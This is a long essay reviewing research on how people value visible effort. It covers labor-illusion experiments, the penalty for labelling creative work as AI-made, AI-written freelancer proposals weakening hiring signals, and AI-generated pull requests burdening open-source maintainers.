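The findings on originals are more about the maker's presence in a work than about effort. Even an artist's quick sketch on a napkin may have plenty of that presence. The findings are also only loosely related to care, since someone can treasure a drawing because Picasso drew it without thinking he cared about its eventual owner.

### Repaying visible work

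People sometimes value effort even when it adds nothing to the result and no maker's feelings are involved. The clearest evidence comes from websites. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) asked 266 people to search a simulated travel site for the same trip. Some got their results at once, and others waited 10 to 60 seconds. While waiting, some saw only a progress bar, and others also saw a changing list of the sites the program was supposedly searching and the fares it was finding. Everyone got the same flights at the same prices.

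People who had watched the supposed work rated the service 5.36 on a seven-point scale, while those who had seen only the bar rated it 4.96. The difference was almost half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The rating combined four questions about the quality of the service, whether people were willing to use it, whether they were willing to pay for it, and whether they thought others would approve of it.

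In a second experiment, 118 people used two competing sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them. When the slow site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%. Each group had only about 30 people, so this is weak evidence that most people would choose to wait. But the gap between 63% and 23% is large and suggests that people resent a delay much less when they can see the work being done.

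To find out why, Buell and Norton gave some people a list of about 100 sites, then had them wait 30 seconds without seeing any searching. This group believed the program had checked about 53 sites, while people who watched it work guessed only 28. Even so, the watchers rated its effort higher (5.50 against 4.75) and valued the service more (5.13 against 4.49). In a later experiment, the program reported searching either 3 sites or 36, and the number had no reliable effect on ratings. People apparently responded to seeing work done and paid little attention to the amount.

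They propose that seeing the work makes people feel the company has made an effort for them, and that their gratitude raises their opinion of the service. Their mediation analysis fits this sequence. However, to measure effort, they also asked people how thorough and how expert the website was, and those sound like judgements of quality. To measure gratitude, they asked people how positive they felt towards the company, which is not very different from asking whether they liked the service. The experiments show convincingly that displaying work raises ratings, but the evidence that it does so through gratitude is weaker.

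Displays of effort can also backfire. In the last experiment, 280 people used a simulated dating site that searched for a match and then showed the same profile with an attractive, average or unattractive photograph. People who got an unattractive match after watching the site search for 15 seconds rated it at 2.47, compared with 3.24 for those who got the same match instantly, perhaps because the visible effort left the site no excuse. With an attractive match, the visible search seemed to help, although that difference could have been due to chance. A maker who publishes a long account of her process also risks making a poor result look worse. But John Gruber was delighted by Royalty's explanation of his four-frames-a-second Flappy Bird, which suggests that crude results don't hurt when the aim was to do something difficult.

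Seeing real people work has similar effects. Buell, Kim and Tsay's *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* (2017) reports two field and two laboratory experiments in food service. Letting customers and staff see each other contributed to a 22.2% rise in customer-reported quality and to faster service. In the laboratory, customers who could watch the work thought the employees were trying harder, appreciated them more and valued the service more. Part of the rise in the field was probably a real improvement, because openness can also encourage effort. Employees who could see their customers felt more appreciated and did a better job.

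People also admire effort in strangers who have done nothing for them. In *The Moralization of Effort*, Celniker, Gregory and colleagues (2023) found across eight studies with 5,502 participants that people take displays of effort as a sign of good moral character. The studies covered paid work, personal fitness and charitable fundraising. Judging that someone has good character is broader than judging that they care about others. Someone may decide that a man who runs every morning is a good person without thinking that he runs for anyone else's benefit.

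### Telling the reasons apart

Most of these experiments allow more than one explanation for the higher ratings. A poem that took 18 hours may seem better written, more heartfelt and more deserving of praise. Readers in Kruger's study learned how long the poet had worked but not why. A sharper test would keep the 18 hours fixed and change the motive. One group would hear that a greetings-card company had paid the poet by the hour, and another that he had written the poem for a dying friend. The two groups should rate the poem about equally if readers treat effort only as a clue to quality, but the second group should like it more if they treat effort as a clue to feeling.

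What people lose when AI reduces the effort behind a work depends on why they cared about that effort. A reader who used it only to guess at quality can still judge the piece by reading it, if she has time. A reader who wanted to know whether the writer meant it can't check this in the same way, because a sincere sentence and an insincere one can be identical. Someone who wants to reward effort has to believe that there was some, which may be one reason people like a work less after learning that AI made it. But visitors to Buell and Norton's travel site felt grateful for a simulated search that no person had carried out, so people who want to reward effort may need only a convincing show of it.

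## Does an AI label lower a work's value, and is missing effort the reason?

People usually rate a story, poem or picture lower when they hear that AI made or helped make it. Researchers call this drop the AI disclosure penalty. The standard test resembles the effort experiments. Researchers keep the work the same and randomly tell some people that AI made it and others that a person did. Any consistent difference in the ratings must then come from the label.

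The test can't show whether AI writes as well as people do. The design also matters, because in some experiments each participant sees works with both labels, which invites them to compare people with machines, while in others each participant sees only one label.

### Early experiments with pictures

Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, showed 149 people thirty AI-made pictures, each randomly labelled as human-made or AI-made. The AI label lowered all four ratings. Liking and beauty fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect, while profundity fell by 0.47 and monetary worth by 0.61. People apparently found the pictures nearly as attractive when they were labelled AI-made, but less meaningful and less valuable.

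People also think a picture took less work when it is labelled as AI-made, as Horton, White and Iyengar found in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023). In one of their six experiments, 789 people rated two paintings. When the second was labelled as AI-made instead of human-made, the average estimate of the time it took fell from about 36 hours to 18, and of its price from about $148 to $112. Its creativity score fell proportionally less, from 4.62 to 4.24.

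Horton and colleagues also found that participants who saw both labels rated the AI-labelled pictures lower on everything, including how bright and colourful they were. When each participant saw only one kind of label, and so had no comparison, most of those differences disappeared, but the AI-labelled pictures still seemed less skilful and less expensive. Those two judgements depend heavily on how people believe a picture was made, whereas anyone can see how colourful it is.

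### Sixteen experiments on writing

The largest body of evidence is about creative writing. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans report 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. They preregistered every experiment, recording their plans publicly before collecting the data. In most of the experiments, ChatGPT wrote the samples, and the researchers told participants either that an AI model had written them or that a participant in an earlier study had.

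Believing that AI was involved lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. A story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would lose about 0.3 points. That is a small drop for any one reader, and a few experiments found no clear drop on some measures. The main finding is that the penalty appeared consistently when the researchers changed the writing, the readers' task and the description of the AI.

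| What the researchers varied | Participants | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Poems in the first or third person | 1,342 | Larger for first-person poems, but clearly so only for enjoyment |
| Prose in the first or third person | 2,753 | No clear difference |
| Human, animal or alien characters | 2,739 | Smaller for aliens on creativity and enjoyment |
| The same, with robots added | 3,510 | No clear reduction for aliens; larger for animals on creativity and quality |
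| Judging the text as art or for its objective quality | 3,590 | No clear difference |
| Reading first about AI's emotional or intellectual abilities | 1,526 | No clear difference |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture | 864, then 909 and 908 | Larger in the first experiment, but not in either repeat |
| Saying that a person had written the text with AI | 665, then 1,572 | About the same as for AI alone |

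The apparent findings about aliens and about the AI with a human name each disappeared when the researchers ran a similar experiment, which shows why the repeats were worthwhile. Berg told Michigan Ross that the team was most surprised by how "sticky" the penalty was.

The last experiment addresses the possibility that ChatGPT's writing was mediocre and the AI label only made readers more willing to say so. It used five stories that had won the *Writer's Digest* short story competition between 2018 and 2022, presumably written without AI. Even so, readers who believed that an AI model had written a story found it less appealing by 0.393 points, and readers who believed that a person had written it using an AI model found it less appealing by 0.390.

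This is discouraging for makers who use AI as one tool among many, although other experiments have had more encouraging results. When Horton and colleagues described a painting as a collaboration between a named artist and an AI program, people rated it below a human painting but above an AI one. They credited the artist with 54% of the labour if they had just seen a painting labelled as AI-made, but only 37% after one labelled as human-made. People seem to have little idea how much a person contributes to joint work, so they judge that contribution against whatever they saw last.

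### The draft that found almost no penalty

The same researchers had earlier been much less sure that the penalty existed. Their draft paper *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, March 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,383 people read short factual or fictional pieces about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the *Mona Lisa*. Being told that ChatGPT had written a piece had no meaningful effect on how creative, good or enjoyable people rated it. In a second experiment, with poems about impermanence, regret and memory, the label did lower ratings, mostly for poems in the first person.

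By 2026 the researchers had concluded that the penalty applies to creative writing in general. Their draft had attributed it to people objecting when AI writes as though it had lived a human life, for example by using "I regret" in a poem. But when they later compared first-person with third-person prose, the penalty was about the same for both, apart from weak evidence of a difference in enjoyment. They also found the penalty in stories about animals and robots.

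The poem experiment became the first of the sixteen experiments. The researchers left an earlier pilot out of their combined analysis because it included non-fiction, and they report that including it gives similar results. This pilot appears to be the draft's experiment on short pieces. Its null result was not strong evidence against a penalty, because the label reduced enjoyment of the poems by only 0.14 standard deviations, and an experiment with 1,383 people would fail to detect an effect of that size about a quarter of the time. The researchers also suggest that attitudes may have changed as the novelty of ChatGPT wore off, or that people may have reacted differently to the better writing of later models.

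Raj and colleagues also suggested in 2023 that the penalty might fade as people got used to AI, because it seemed smaller among readers who knew the tools well. The later experiments found no consistent difference between these readers and others. But those experiments ended in June 2024, and both the models and people's experience of them have changed a great deal since.

### How an AI label changes perceived effort

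If missing effort explains the penalty, an AI label should make people think less effort went into a work, and this belief should lower their opinion of it. There is good evidence that labels change perceived effort. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, showed 618 people in South Korea one of two short videos, both made by people. In one, a hand copied out a thoughtful passage with a fountain pen to piano music. In the other, a performer made fast geometric shapes with their fingers to an electronic beat. The video carried a label meaning "made by the creator", one meaning "AI-generated", or no label.

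Viewers rated the effort behind the video on a seven-point scale, with questions about time, energy, practice, care and thought. After adjustment for differences between the groups, such as age and trust in labels, the average was 3.48 with the AI label, 4.19 with no label and 4.40 with the human label. Compared with no label, the AI label lowered the rating by about 0.7 points, and the human label raised it by 0.2 points, which could easily have been chance.

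The AI label reduced perceived effort about as much for the handwriting as for the finger dance, although the researchers had expected a larger drop for the more meaningful video. People who trusted labels more saw more effort in the videos overall, but the difference in perceived effort between the labels didn't depend on this trust.

Lim and colleagues then asked whether viewers would save the video, consider following its creator or look for similar videos, partly to teach the platform's algorithm what they liked. Viewers who saw more effort in the video were more willing to do so. The AI label had no clear effect of its own once the researchers accounted for perceived effort and for viewers' belief that they could influence the algorithm. This fits the idea that viewers want to reward hard work, but the researchers measured only intentions, and people may also see more effort in videos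 they already like.

A label changes people's opinions when it contradicts what they would otherwise have assumed. The word "handmade" makes a mug more attractive because shoppers probably assume that mugs come from factories. Viewers of a short video already assume that a person made it, so the human label had little effect.

### How much of the penalty comes from effort?

*Machine heuristic in algorithm aversion* (Heimstad, Wien and Gaustad, 2025) concludes that people view AI's work differently from identical human work partly because they see less effort and less creativity in it. A partial explanation seems right, because the evidence supports several overlapping ones.

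In three of their sixteen experiments, Raj, Berg and Seamans asked readers how much effort they thought had gone into a story. When they compared readers who thought equal effort had gone in, the AI label no longer counted against the story in any of the three, and in at least two it counted in the story's favour. Taken alone, these results suggest that perceived effort could account for the whole penalty for the AI label.

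But the label lowered almost everything the researchers measured. Readers also found the stories less human, moving, meaningful and authentic, and several of these judgments could explain the penalty just as well. As with love and handmade products, the causation may also run the other way. A reader who dislikes a story because AI wrote it may rate it lower on every question, so each rating seems to explain the others.

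The researchers favor perceived authenticity as the explanation for the penalty. It accounted for the penalty in every experiment that measured it, including the later ones, which used several questions instead of one. Readers who found a text more authentic also rated it higher, even after the analysis controlled for the other possible explanations. Authenticity is closer than effort to what many readers want from a poem, since a note written in a minute can be more sincere than one that took a week. But a lack of effort could make readers doubt that a writer meant what they wrote, so both explanations could be true.

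Another of Horton and colleagues' results is harder to explain by effort. People rated a painting labeled as human-made as more creative if they had just seen one labeled as AI-made than if they had just seen another labeled as human-made. Its creativity score rose from 4.62 to 4.85, but the estimated time it took to make, if anything, fell from 36 hours to about 33. In a later experiment with 709 people, the creativity score again rose, while the estimated time stayed at about 31 hours.

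Effort also seems to count for more when it comes from a person. In a second experiment, Bellaiche and colleagues asked 148 people how much effort they thought each picture had taken. With their other judgements held constant, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 0.11 more points of liking for pictures labelled as AI-made and about 0.23 more for those labelled as human-made. People may discount a machine's effort because a machine gives up nothing by working, and in the signalling model, work shows care only if the maker gives something up to do it.

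### When less effort looks more creative

Kamper, Lin and Holyoak's *Is AI-assisted Creativity an "Original Sin"?* (2025) seems at first to contradict the effort explanation. They were interested in a copyright dispute over *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture Jason Allen made with 624 prompts to an image generator and some editing in Photoshop. It won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, but the US Copyright Office refused to register it. The researchers wanted to know whether ordinary people would also count an AI starting point against a finished work.

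The 119 participants, all students, read about a digital artist called Alex. He made a first picture either with his own drawing tools or by refining prompts to an AI system, and it took him less than one hour, 10 hours or 100 hours. He then made a second version using only his drawing tools. Participants rated how much creativity had gone into the second version on a five-point scale. The average rating was 2.19 when the first picture took less than an hour, 2.21 when it took 10 hours and 2.10 when it took 100.

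The researchers suggest that people associate creativity with spontaneity, which would fit the earlier result with everyday drawings. But the difference here is only about a tenth of a point, and people rated the second picture, while the hours went into the first. Someone who hears that Alex spent 100 hours on the original may simply feel that he had less left to add. The experiment is poor evidence that hard work makes a finished picture look less creative, and it does little to show whether effort explains the AI penalty.

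In Kamper's study, whether Alex had begun with AI or his own drawing had no reliable effect on the creativity ratings, but the amount he changed had a large effect. The average rose from 1.23 when he changed nothing to 3.34 when he changed the picture dramatically. This looks very different from the result for the prize-winning stories, where help from AI counted against the supposed author as much as if AI had done everything. The most likely reason is that Kamper's participants could see both versions and knew that a person had made every change, whereas the readers of the stories heard only that AI had been involved. The questions also differed, since the students judged what Alex had added and the readers judged the whole story.

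### When AI seems to try harder

An AI label doesn't always make people think that less effort went into something. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which people chose between sympathetic replies from a person and from an AI system. In three of them, participants imagined a situation such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They picked a source, read a reply that really came from it, and rated the reply and the effort behind it.

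Participants thought the AI replies had taken more effort in all four studies. The gap was about 0.8 points when undergraduates wrote the human replies and participants rated effort after each reply. It was 0.3 points when the researchers used human replies that others had rated highly or that trained crisis responders had written. In the last study, people described real events from their lives and received a reply from a stranger or from ChatGPT about eight hours later or within the following day. The AI replies still seemed to have taken slightly more effort.

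The replies themselves differed, so this isn't a test of the label alone. It shows that readers also infer effort from the text, and that a good enough text can outweigh what they know about its source. The narrower gap with better human writers supports this. The result is therefore compatible with Lim's, where the videos were identical and only the label could affect people's judgments.

It is still odd that people would credit a program with trying hard. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered as though the AI were human, or may have seen effort in the reply without considering how easily the program produced it. If the second explanation is right, people who know they are talking to a machine can still respond to signs of effort in its replies.

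Perceived effort was also closely related to whether people felt heard, and in two of the studies this relationship was significantly stronger for human replies than for AI ones. This matches the pattern in Bellaiche's study of pictures. People seem to appreciate effort from either source but get more from it when it comes from a person.

### Do people act on their ratings?

A lower rating harms a writer only if readers also stop reading or paying. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Abel and Johnson (2025) tested this with 654 people in the United States. Everyone read part of a short story by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, labelled as written by either a human or ChatGPT. They then said how much money they would give up, and how much typing they would do, to read the ending. Their answers had real consequences, unlike the prices people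 put on a picture in a survey.

The AI label lowered ratings of the story's authenticity, creativity and literary merit, as usual. But people spent just as long reading it, and were willing to pay and work just as much for the ending. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing over AI writing. Participants who went on to the typing task copied about 19% more words in a minute if their story had the AI label. The reason is unclear, and the result deserves little weight until someone replicates it.

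One of the sixteen experiments on writing included a smaller test of the same kind, in which participants could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample. When the supposed AI author had a human name and picture, the label made the story less appealing but did not significantly change how many people gave up the bonus. Hypothetical choices seem to follow ratings more closely. Nikolova and colleagues describe an experiment by Millet and others in which 800 people in Britain were less willing to buy an art poster with an AI label, but nobody had to pay for one.

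Wenger's studies show a mismatch in the other direction. People rated the AI replies as more empathetic and said they felt more heard by them, yet they chose the human source between 57% and 62% of the time. In the study about their own lives, this choice decided who would actually write to them. So people may still pay for work they mark down for being AI-made, or prefer a person even when they rate the AI's work highly. This could be because choosing a source and rating a text are different tasks. Someone who picks the human reply may want to know that another person thought about their trouble, which a machine can't offer even if its reply is better written.

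Nikolova and colleagues' own experiment found a change in behavior, though in participants' work rather than their spending. They asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to judge three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. They told half that a marketing professional had written the slogans and the other half that AI-powered marketing software had. At the end, everyone could suggest a slogan of their own.

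About a quarter of the participants offered an idea. The AI label reduced that share by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13%, and most of this effect came from the Dutch sample. The label also made judging slogans feel very slightly less meaningful. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including that people may see little point in offering an idea when a machine has already done the creative part.

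This result is compatible with Abel and Johnson's. Their participants were working to get the end of a story they wanted to finish, and the ending was the same whoever had written it. The slogan was a voluntary, unrewarded contribution, so it could matter more whether people felt anyone needed it. Perhaps AI labels have less effect on what people will consume than on what they will contribute for nothing. This is a guess, since there is only one experiment of each kind, and neither shows what happens in a real market, where buyers can read reviews and choose among many works.

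### What people assume when there is no label

Most works carry no label, and several experiments suggest that audiences then assume a person made them. In Lim's study, people who saw no label rated the creator's effort about the same as people who saw the human label did. In a pilot for Horton's experiments, 105 people guessed where 28 pictures had come from on a scale from 1 (definitely human-made) to 6 (definitely AI-made). The human pictures averaged 2.60 and the AI pictures 2.65, so people tended to guess "human" for both and couldn't tell them apart.

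That pilot and the first of those experiments were done before AI pictures were common, but people still seem to make the assumption. Zhu and Molnar's email readers seem to have made it too, although many of them used AI for their own messages. Lim's participants tended to agree that AI content was filling their feeds and that human work was getting harder to find, but those who agreed most strongly gave no more extra credit to the human label than others did.

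Viewers may not have been certain that the unlabelled videos were human-made. Those videos scored 0.21 points below the human-labelled ones, while the AI-labelled videos scored 0.92 below. If viewers weighted their scores by how likely each origin seemed, they gave an unlabelled video about a 23% chance of being AI-made. But the 0.21-point gap could be due to chance, in which case they may not have considered that the unlabelled videos could be AI-made.

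Readers assume that a person wrote a work unless they are told otherwise. A writer who discloses using AI can expect lower ratings, while one who doesn't disclose it gets the credit that readers give to people, unless somebody finds out. A writer who does everything by hand gains little by saying so. The penalty therefore falls mainly on makers who are honest about using AI.

People who know that some works are AI-made, but not which ones, may become suspicious of all of them. Horton and colleagues told one group that AI had made some of the pictures, without saying which. This group rated the pictures as less skilful than people who had heard nothing about AI did. Their ratings were also more divided, which suggests that they were guessing which pictures were AI-made and marking those down. Since people in the pilot couldn't tell AI pictures from human ones, many of the pictures marked down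 must have been made by humans.

Lim and colleagues think a human label could become valuable if AI work becomes so common that people stop assuming unlabelled videos are made by humans. Makers who work by hand would then have a reason to label their work, but others would have a reason to use the label falsely, so it would have value only if audiences had grounds to believe it.

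## Has cheap production weakened signals in hiring and open-source software?

Unlike the people in label experiments, employers rarely find out whether AI wrote an applicant's letter, and people who run software projects often can't tell how much work went into a change a stranger submits. Records from a freelancing website and open-source projects show how both groups have behaved since AI made such work easy to produce.

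### Two minutes of attention

On Freelancer.com, someone who needs a website fixed posts a description of the job. Freelancers reply with a price, called a bid, and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert analysed about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

To estimate effort, the researchers used click records to measure the time between a freelancer first opening a job post and applying for it, ignoring times under four seconds or over 12 minutes. To measure tailoring, they had a language model score each proposal on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the freelancer had read the details and understood the goal, and these counted double. The other four covered general matters such as clear English. A near-copy of another proposal by the same freelancer scored zero on the five job-specific questions.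 In a small sample, the model disagreed with human readers no more than the readers disagreed with each other.

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employers valued tailored proposals. Scoring about 3 points higher (one standard deviation) on the 18-point tailoring scale helped a freelancer as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because freelancers who spent longer on a proposal usually produced a more tailored one and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

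The average freelancer took only 1.47 minutes to read the post, write the proposal and send it, and half took 42 seconds or less. That is too little effort to count as craft, but employers could still learn something from it because many applicants didn't do even that much. With so little effort involved, AI only had to save applicants a minute or two to spoil the signal.

In April 2023 the website added a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it later averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. By the last months of the study, the advantage of a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored had fallen from $26 to about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted a five-star result. Scores varied more than before, but the differences gave employers less information about the applicants.

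Among the AI-written proposals, those that took longer were less tailored to the job post, possibly because the tool's draft already followed the post closely and freelancers who edited it replaced some of that text. The time a freelancer spent still predicted a five-star result almost as strongly as before, but employers could no longer see that effort in the text.

### The simulated market

Galdin and Silbert also estimated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. They modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals, leaving employers with only prices and public facts such as each freelancer's reputation. In this simulated market, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tend to charge more, which puts them at a disadvantage when employers have little to compare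 except price.

Those percentages are estimates from a model, but Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*, reports them as changes that took place after AI arrived. The real market never changed that much, since tailoring kept more than half of its dollar value. The model also infers people's ability from their bids and the time they spent on proposals, not from a direct test. The evidence that tailoring lost value is much firmer than the estimate of who would lose work.

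### What employers did instead

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied 5.8 million bids for programming and internet marketing jobs from the months around the launch of the same website's writing tool. They measured how tailored each cover letter was by how much its distinctive words overlapped with those in the job post. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private chats started by the employer) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

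The change appeared within a month. The link between good letters and callbacks weakened by 51% among employers who had recently hired someone in the same field, and by 29% among the rest. Employers who had hired recently may have noticed sooner that good letters had become common.

The link between freelancers' letters and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the latter may have been written with ChatGPT, but freelancers who still wrote their own letters probably lost some of the benefit of doing so.

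Employers turned to work histories instead. The link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which is based on past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs led to a hire, how many were completed or what they paid. This suggests that work histories partly replaced the lost information, though newcomers have no history to show. However, Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers can see about a freelancer, including reputation, explains only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers may therefore have been hiring less able freelancers while filling the same number of jobs.

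Effort still seemed to matter among freelancers who used the tool. They sent more than three quarters of their AI-written letters within a minute of the click. When the same freelancer spent about three minutes longer than usual on a letter, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a big difference when the average was 0.44%. The extra time may not have caused the difference, because freelancers may edit more carefully when a job suits them. But the result is consistent with employers still being able to recognise some kinds of attention that the tailoring scores missed.

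### From ability to care

Both studies are about ability and fit. A tailored letter may show that a freelancer is interested in a job, but neither study measured whether freelancers cared about the client or the finished work. Unlike an employer, someone choosing a novel can also try a few pages of the finished book first.

The loss of credit for people who don't use AI, such as an illustrator who spent years on a portfolio, is the effect most likely to carry over to creative work, but the speed of the change may not. An employer compares dozens of proposals and bears the consequences of a bad choice, whereas the email readers in Zhu and Molnar's experiment judged one message with nothing at stake and hardly discounted it. An illustrator applying for commissions is more like the freelancers, while a poem shared with friends is likely to be read more like that email.

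### What a contribution used to show

Open-source software bears more directly on whether effort shows care, because many contributors are unpaid. Projects publish their code and have traditionally let anyone suggest a change by opening a pull request. The maintainers, who run the project, review the request and decide whether to merge the change into the software.

Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a tool for querying data. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) explains that he used to feel anyone who had cared enough to learn the software, its programming language and the project's procedures deserved a proper review. He saw their effort as evidence of commitment to the project, and his own effort in reviewing as evidence of his commitment to the community.

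Andreas Kling, founder of the web browser project Ladybird, relied on a similar inference about trust. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* (2026), he writes that a substantial change used to imply substantial effort, which was "a reasonable proxy for good faith". Commitment and good faith are closer to care than the coding ability that employers on Freelancer.com were looking for, though neither is quite the same as care.

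Maintainers who like AI describe the old barrier in much the same way. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, is enthusiastic about using AI for his own programming, but says that contributing used to be like carving a request out of granite, which kept the numbers down. It also kept out some useful people. GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, says in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (February 2026) that the effort "filtered for engagement" but also excluded people. GitHub had spent years making it easier to contribute.

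In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) points out that contributors also have something to gain, because GitHub displays their contributions on their profiles, where recruiters look for them. Someone can now ask an AI model to find interesting projects, find problems in them and submit fixes, without using any of the software. This can "create the illusion to outsiders that you care". Neil admits his suspicion about how many people do this is partly cynicism. GitHub thinks most contributors mean well, and Lamb agrees, but people who want to help can still submit work without checking whether it's useful.

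### When reviewing takes longer than making

Reviewing a change takes hours if the maintainer has to work out what it does, whether it solves a real problem and what else it might break. AI has cut the time needed to write a change by much more than the time needed to understand one. Furze's *The Effort Economy of Slop* draws on a definition of slop as something that takes more human effort to consume than to produce. He argues that AI moves the effort of sorting and checking from the producer to the audience, as when a teacher works hard to comment on an essay that took a student little effort.

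DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. The number of people sending their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. A volunteer project would once have welcomed that growth, but Lamb could no longer give everyone a proper review, and this made him question the future of open source.

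In *Stay away from my trash!*, Steve Ruiz (2026), who founded the drawing software tldraw, describes receiving pull requests that looked good and passed the automatic tests. His team had started merging some of them when he noticed that the contributors nearly always ignored the project's form for describing a change. Some abandoned large pieces of work because they hadn't signed the contributor agreement. Several had sent dozens of requests to dozens of projects.

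Some of the strangest requests turned out to be partly Ruiz's own fault. He had set up an AI command that turned his hurried notes about bugs into full reports. When a note was too vague, the AI invented a bug or a bad solution, and the report still looked professional. Outsiders gave these reports to their own AI tools, which wrote fixes for problems that didn't exist. The reports hid the maintainer's lack of effort from contributors. Nobody would have spent days acting on his old one-line notes, because they were so obviously careless.

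Ruiz concluded that the value of outside code is "probably less than zero", for two separate reasons. Good and bad requests have become hard to tell apart, and even good code is worth less when the maintainer can easily produce it himself.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the second reason matters. Suppose a maintainer needs five hours to write a fix by hand and one hour to review somebody else's. If half of the requests are good, each review takes an hour and saves him 2.5 hours on average, so reviewing is worthwhile. Now suppose AI lets him write and check the fix himself in half an hour, because he already knows how the software fits together. Reviewing an outsider's version would then lose him half an hour even if every request were good, so a perfect test of who had worked hard wouldn't make reviewing worthwhile.

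AI could also reduce the work of reviewing, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examines projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and dealt with about 14% more comments on each. Their total workload rose, though some of the additional pull requests may have been useful ones that would otherwise have waited.

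### Closing the door

In January 2026, tldraw announced that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. Ruiz and his team at tldraw use AI to write code, and he wasn't objecting to it. He still wanted outsiders to contribute "reporting, discussion, perspective, and care". His first big contribution to Excalidraw, another drawing program, was new arrowheads. The hard part was agreeing on how users should choose them, and he stayed with it because he wanted little dots on his arrows. He thinks the same change would still need someone who cared that much, even if AI wrote all the code.

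Ladybird went further in June by closing every public pull request, including those already waiting. Kling also ruled out sending code by email or any other route. A browser has to handle untrusted material from the internet, so a single well-hidden flaw could be enough for an attacker. Kling's developers use AI every day themselves. He says it matters who will take responsibility for the code, not whether someone typed it by hand. Ladybird still accepts bug reports, test results and discussion.

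Shigeoka (2026) reports in *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* that the maintainers of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, announced in January that they would close uninvited pull requests without reviewing them. Other projects are giving the work of handling pull requests to their own AI agents. MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that the AI SDK, a toolkit from the software company Vercel, had almost 800 pull requests waiting by late June, and that Vercel set up a team of agents to deal with them.

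The curl project, which maintains a data-transfer tool, used to pay people who found security flaws. It ended the payments in January, after so many fabricated AI-written reports arrived that fewer than 5% were valid. When AI lets people produce a report with almost no effort, removing the reward is one of the few ways left to discourage those who don't care about the work, but it also stops rewarding those who do it carefully.

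DataFusion still accepts contributions from outsiders. They may have only three requests under review at once, which forces them to choose the ones that matter most. Lamb also asks for revisions much more often. In one case he repeatedly asked an author to read the long AI-written comments in the code and explain them in their own words, and the change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191. The work he asked for improved the code and showed that the author was willing to do it.

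Newcomers bear much of the burden of these policies. Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* says that the project will take code only from long-term contributors because time for reviews is limited. One person who had been helping for a year asked whether they still qualified. As on Freelancer.com, people with an established record have an advantage over newcomers.

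### How widespread the problem is

These accounts come from maintainers with a reason to complain, and they may not be typical. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular and mature projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or renamed as AI slop. It found 1,786 up to the end of July 2026. The monthly number was 13 or lower until September 2025, then rose to 342 in May 2026 and stayed at about that level through July.

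Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any, and two of them accounted for 42% of the total. Other projects may have had the problem too, since a maintainer who simply closes a bad request, as many probably do, wouldn't appear in the count. The rise could also partly reflect maintainers picking up the word "slop". The study is better evidence that maintainers increasingly identify a problem than of how many projects have it.

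Most of the flagged requests were small, with a median of 37 lines added or removed. Maintainers rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days. More than half of the authors had sent only one, so people flooding projects with requests were only part of the problem. Authors disclosed using AI in 14% of cases. Maintainers usually gave no reason for rejecting the work, and when they did, it was sometimes only a feeling that the work looked like AI.

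Raskin and colleagues cite an analysis of 294 projects that covers more than the labelled cases. It found that pull requests rose in 2025 while the share merged fell, and that the share fell further for people who contributed only once. This could mean that more of the requests were poor, but overworked maintainers might also have become quicker to refuse good ones.

Reviewers seem to hold AI-written code to a stricter standard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a survey in which reviewers said how willing they would be to accept changes without further explanation if the changes had passed automatic tests. For changes that tidy up code without altering what it does, 146 reviewers were less willing when AI had written the change and 21 were more willing. The difference was smaller for added tests, with 81 less willing and 39 more willing. Experienced reviewers were no less affected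 than others. Readers similarly mark down stories labelled as AI-written, but code reviewers have a practical reason to want an explanation, since a person who wrote the code by hand can usually say why it works.

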